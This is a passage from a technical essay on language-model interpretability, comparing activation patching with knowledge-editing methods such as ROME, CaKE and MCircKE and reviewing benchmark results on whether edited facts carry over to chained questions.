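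The joint flip rate would count the items on which the name, the end time and the booking all change to the rugby answers, with the probe reading recorded separately. For the tool call, only the intended outcome should count, because an intervention can stop the original action without producing the intended one. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) tested models that could call a tool, ask for information, answer directly or decline. They tried to correct 87 cases in which Qwen3-8B called a tool when it should have declined. The intervention stopped 52 of these calls, but only 38 became refusals, and the other 14 became different mistakes. Similarly, in the proposed experiment, a patched model that asks which sport the teams play would have changed its action without adopting the new content.

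Li and Li also found that an intervention in Phi-3.5-mini produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions but made 52 of the 93 initially correct decisions it touched wrong. This is a good reason to include bookings that don't depend on the sport, such as a meeting room for eight people. Patches can also make a response unreadable, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports how often this happens alongside its flip rates. Unreadable responses should count as failed flips, since leaving them out would make a damaging patch look more successful.

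If all three answers changed with the fixed sentence, several later computations would be using the sport from the patched passage without help from its name in the text. If the end time and the booking changed only with free reasoning, and copying that reasoning into an unpatched run had the same effect, the new sport would be reaching those answers through the text the model wrote.

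## Editing a stored fact and checking its consequences

An activation patch lasts for one run, while knowledge editing changes the model's weights to replace one stored fact permanently. For example, an edit that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister should also change the model's answer about who is married to the prime minister. In early tests of such consequences, edits nearly always changed the direct answer but rarely changed the answers that depended on it, so their effect looks local.

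A patch replaces content in the model's current activations, such as the sport that a passage implies, whereas an edit changes a stored association, so that a mention of the office leads to a different name. The new name enters the residual stream only if a later prompt triggers the changed weights.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To locate facts, they added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", and then restored one internal state at a time. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. MLPs contributed much more at this token than attention did.

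ROME therefore treats one MLP matrix W as a lookup table, in which a vector for the subject (the key, k\*) retrieves a vector for the fact (the value, v\*). It changes the matrix to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and Λ is the vector that makes Ŵk\* = v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k), so the edit strongly affects only keys that resemble k\*. The edit works like an activation patch applied whenever the edited subject appears.

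ROME finds v\* by searching for a vector that makes the model output the new name, with a penalty for changing the model's general description of the subject. The search does not reward a correct answer about the new prime minister's wife.

ROME works very well by its own measures. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, its edits made the new answer more probable than the old one on 99.9% of the original prompts and 99.1% of paraphrases.

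### Two benchmarks from 2023

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested edits with questions that chain two to four facts. They used only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact, and counted a chain as correct if the model answered any of three phrasings of the question correctly. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the chained questions correctly, compared with 40.5% before editing. On a second set, based on real changes of office holders, it recalled every new fact but answered only 0.3% of the chained questions correctly, so the direct and chained answers changed together on at most 0.3% of these items.

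Before editing, GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the chained questions correctly, often failing to combine facts it knew, so even a perfect edit would probably have left many chained answers wrong. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised its accuracy after editing from 0.3% to 11.3%.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that covers more kinds of consequence. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother. The model should name the same brother for "Prince Roger Nelson", give the brother's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does, and still name the same mother for Prince. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had changed the direct answer, so the direct success rate is 100% by construction.

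Edited models answered at least 86.8% of questions correctly in every setting when the question used another name for the subject. With ROME in GPT-2 XL, accuracy was about 38% on questions that combined the new fact with another one, and 26.5% on questions that required a logical inference. But accuracy was also only 37.6% on facts about the same subject that should have stayed the same, even though the model had known them before the edit. Much of the failure may therefore be general damage to the model's ability to retrieve facts about the subject.

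The wrong answers suggest that the dependent computations did not simply keep using the old fact. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits in a LLaMA model, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of cases. It gave no real answer in 45% and a wrong or unrelated answer in the rest. The sample includes questions whose answers should not have changed, but the old answer would still be more common if those computations had simply kept using the old fact.

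The same LLaMA model scored an average of 29 points higher when Cohen and colleagues left its weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". The model could therefore work out many of the consequences when given the fact as text.

### Better results in 2025 and 2026

Later methods have closed much of this gap. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on tasks that require the new fact. If a person's citizenship changes to Japanese, for example, the model reads that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and must give the page that mentions this person's country. The training adjusts every layer. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCircKE, which finds the attention and MLP components that matter for a chained question and then trains only those.

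| Model and type of edit | Method | Single facts correct | Chained questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, office holders (2023) | ROME | 100% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, office holders (2025) | ROME | 89.5% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, office holders (2025) | CaKE | 91.5% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, office holders (2025) | CaKE | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-J, invented facts (2026) | MCircKE | 85.2% | 59.3% |
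| Qwen2.5-7B, invented facts (2026) | MCircKE | 87.9% | 46.2% |

MCircKE also reached 98.9% on chained questions about office holders in GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters. The very low scores of 2023 were therefore due more to the editing methods than to any fixed limit of transformers. Invented facts remain harder. Even with CaKE, the 70-billion-parameter model correctly answered only about 65% of the chained questions about them.

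Comparisons are safest within a single study. On the same invented facts, Zhao and colleagues report 39.0% for ROME in Qwen2.5-7B, while Yao and colleagues report 8.8% in the instruction-tuned version.

RippleEdits is still difficult. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores of 14% to 17% on Qwen2.5-7B for three methods that change or add weights, including ROME. Retrieving the new fact and adding it to the prompt scored 44%, the best result in that comparison.

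### One edit and four questions

The example below uses a model trained while Johnson was prime minister and Sunak was chancellor (finance minister). No published test appears to score all four of the following questions after the same edit, so the last column combines findings from separate studies of ROME.

| Question | Before the edit | If every consequence follows | Likely result with ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
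| Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak | Rishi Sunak |
| Who heads the United Kingdom's government? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak | Usually Rishi Sunak |
| Who is married to the British prime minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty | Usually a wrong answer |
| Which office does Rishi Sunak hold? | Chancellor | Prime minister | Usually chancellor |

The edited model usually gives the new answer to a paraphrase because the paraphrase contains the same subject, so the model produces a similar key. How often this works depends on the edited layer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-J gave the new answer to 92.5% of rephrased questions after edits at layer 5, but to 31.7% after edits at layer 20. The keys for the two phrasings were also less alike at deeper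 layers.

The reverse question starts from Sunak, whose key the edit did not target. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits, and *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) describes this limitation as common to all editing algorithms. Evidence from Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry's *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) suggests that even models trained to answer in both directions store each direction as a separate entry.

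The question about the prime minister's wife comes closest to testing broadcast, because answering it requires the name that the edit changed. The edited model could answer it incorrectly for at least three reasons.

### Several places for one fact

A model may retrieve the same fact at different depths depending on the question. According to *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024), the model uses early MLP layers at the subject's token when the question is direct, but deeper layers at the last token when the fact is needed for a later, unstated step. To answer "Who is the prime minister of the country where Big Ben stands?", the model has to work out the country first, and by then the computation may already be past the edited layer.

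He and colleagues tested this by making the same edit at different depths in GPT-J. The table shows their accuracy on two-step questions.

| Edited layers | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

Early edits worked better for the first step and late edits for the second, as this explanation predicts. The jump to 39.8% with six copies is less convincing. When the new fact is the second step, the new name is the correct answer, so a model that gives this name too readily would also score well. The six copies did have this kind of side effect, since the share of similar subjects that kept their correct answers on a separate test fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. Accuracy did not improve for first-step facts, where the new name is the wrong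 answer.

### A promoted word

The edit may make the model more likely to output "Rishi Sunak" without changing whom it treats as prime minister. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024), ROME raised the average probability of the new name from 0.27% to 41.03% on chained questions where that name was a wrong answer. So an edited model might answer "Rishi Sunak" when asked who is married to the prime minister. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that after an edit changed an actress's mother tongue to English, the model also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

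To measure how often the new name was blocking a correct answer, He and colleagues removed it from the possible outputs for questions where the new fact was the first step. After edits at layer 5, the number of correct answers rose from 85 to 121, the same as for the unedited model without any removal. For these early edits, the model had often found the right second answer but ranked the new name above it. After edits at layer 20, the number rose only from 28 to 30, so the remaining failures must have had other causes.

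This result also affects how to interpret the evidence for better editing methods. Zhao and colleagues found that MCircKE raised the new intermediate name's median rank among possible tokens at the final layer from 1,072 to 34. They take this as a sign that the model uses the name in its reasoning, but simply promoting the name as an output word would also raise its rank there.

### A first step that comes too late

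Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied how unedited models complete two-step prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied internal states into a second prompt that makes the model describe what the state represents. John Lennon typically became readable in the early layers, at the end of the phrase about the song, and Yoko Ono became readable in later layers, at the last token. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife.

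To test this, Biran and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong although it answered correctly when asked for each of the two facts separately. They copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to finish the calculation. This "back-patching" could correct 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and token. These are upper limits, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs.

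Direct evidence that the intermediate name appears later in failed cases is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, it first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failed cases and at layer 8.9 in successful ones. But in two of the six models, it appeared slightly earlier in failed cases. Late resolution therefore explains some failures. In others, the name may be too weak or may never reach the last token, and Yao and colleagues found both patterns in Llama 3 8B.

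### The same failures under activation patching

Yao and colleagues also patched the intermediate answer directly. In a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced France with China at the last token, which should change the final answer to the renminbi. Such patches produced the expected answer in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B, in line with the two-step swaps in Claude. After ROME edits, the same Llama model answered less than a fifth of chained questions correctly. The questions differ, but the gap suggests that the second lookup usually uses a new intermediate answer when one is present, and that ROME edits often fail to put it there.

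Some causes of failed edits would also produce a partial flip under patching:

| Cause | Could it also make a patch flip only some readouts? |
|---|---|
| The fact is stored in several places | Yes, if consumers read separate copies and the patch replaces only one |
| The intervention promotes an output word | Yes, if the patched direction mainly raises that word's score |
| The first step comes too late | Yes, if the patch comes after the layers where a consumer reads the content |
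| A new context does not trigger the edit | No, because the experimenter inserts the content in every run |
| The reverse fact has its own entry | No, because the reverse question does not depend on the patched content |

Only the first of these causes is much evidence about whether consumers share the same content. Repeating the patch at earlier layers and with a whole donor vector would help rule out the possibilities that the patch was applied too late or that it only promoted a particular word.

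Failed edits are weak evidence against broadcast because broadcast concerns what happens to content once it is active. If the question about the prime minister's wife never activates a representation of Sunak in the residual stream, there is nothing new to broadcast. Successful edits are also weak evidence for broadcast. CaKE trains every layer on tasks that use the new fact, so it could store a separate copy of the fact in each route, and the answers would agree without a shared state.

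An edit would be more informative if combined with an internal measurement. After a ROME edit, the experimenter could ask the model about the prime minister's wife and check whether Sunak appears in the middle layers before the answer. Suppose Sunak appears early and strongly, and the model can name Sunak's wife when asked directly. If it still answers "Carrie Johnson", the lookup must get the prime minister from another source, which would be evidence against a single shared content. If Sunak never appears, the result concerns only how the model stores and retrieves the fact.
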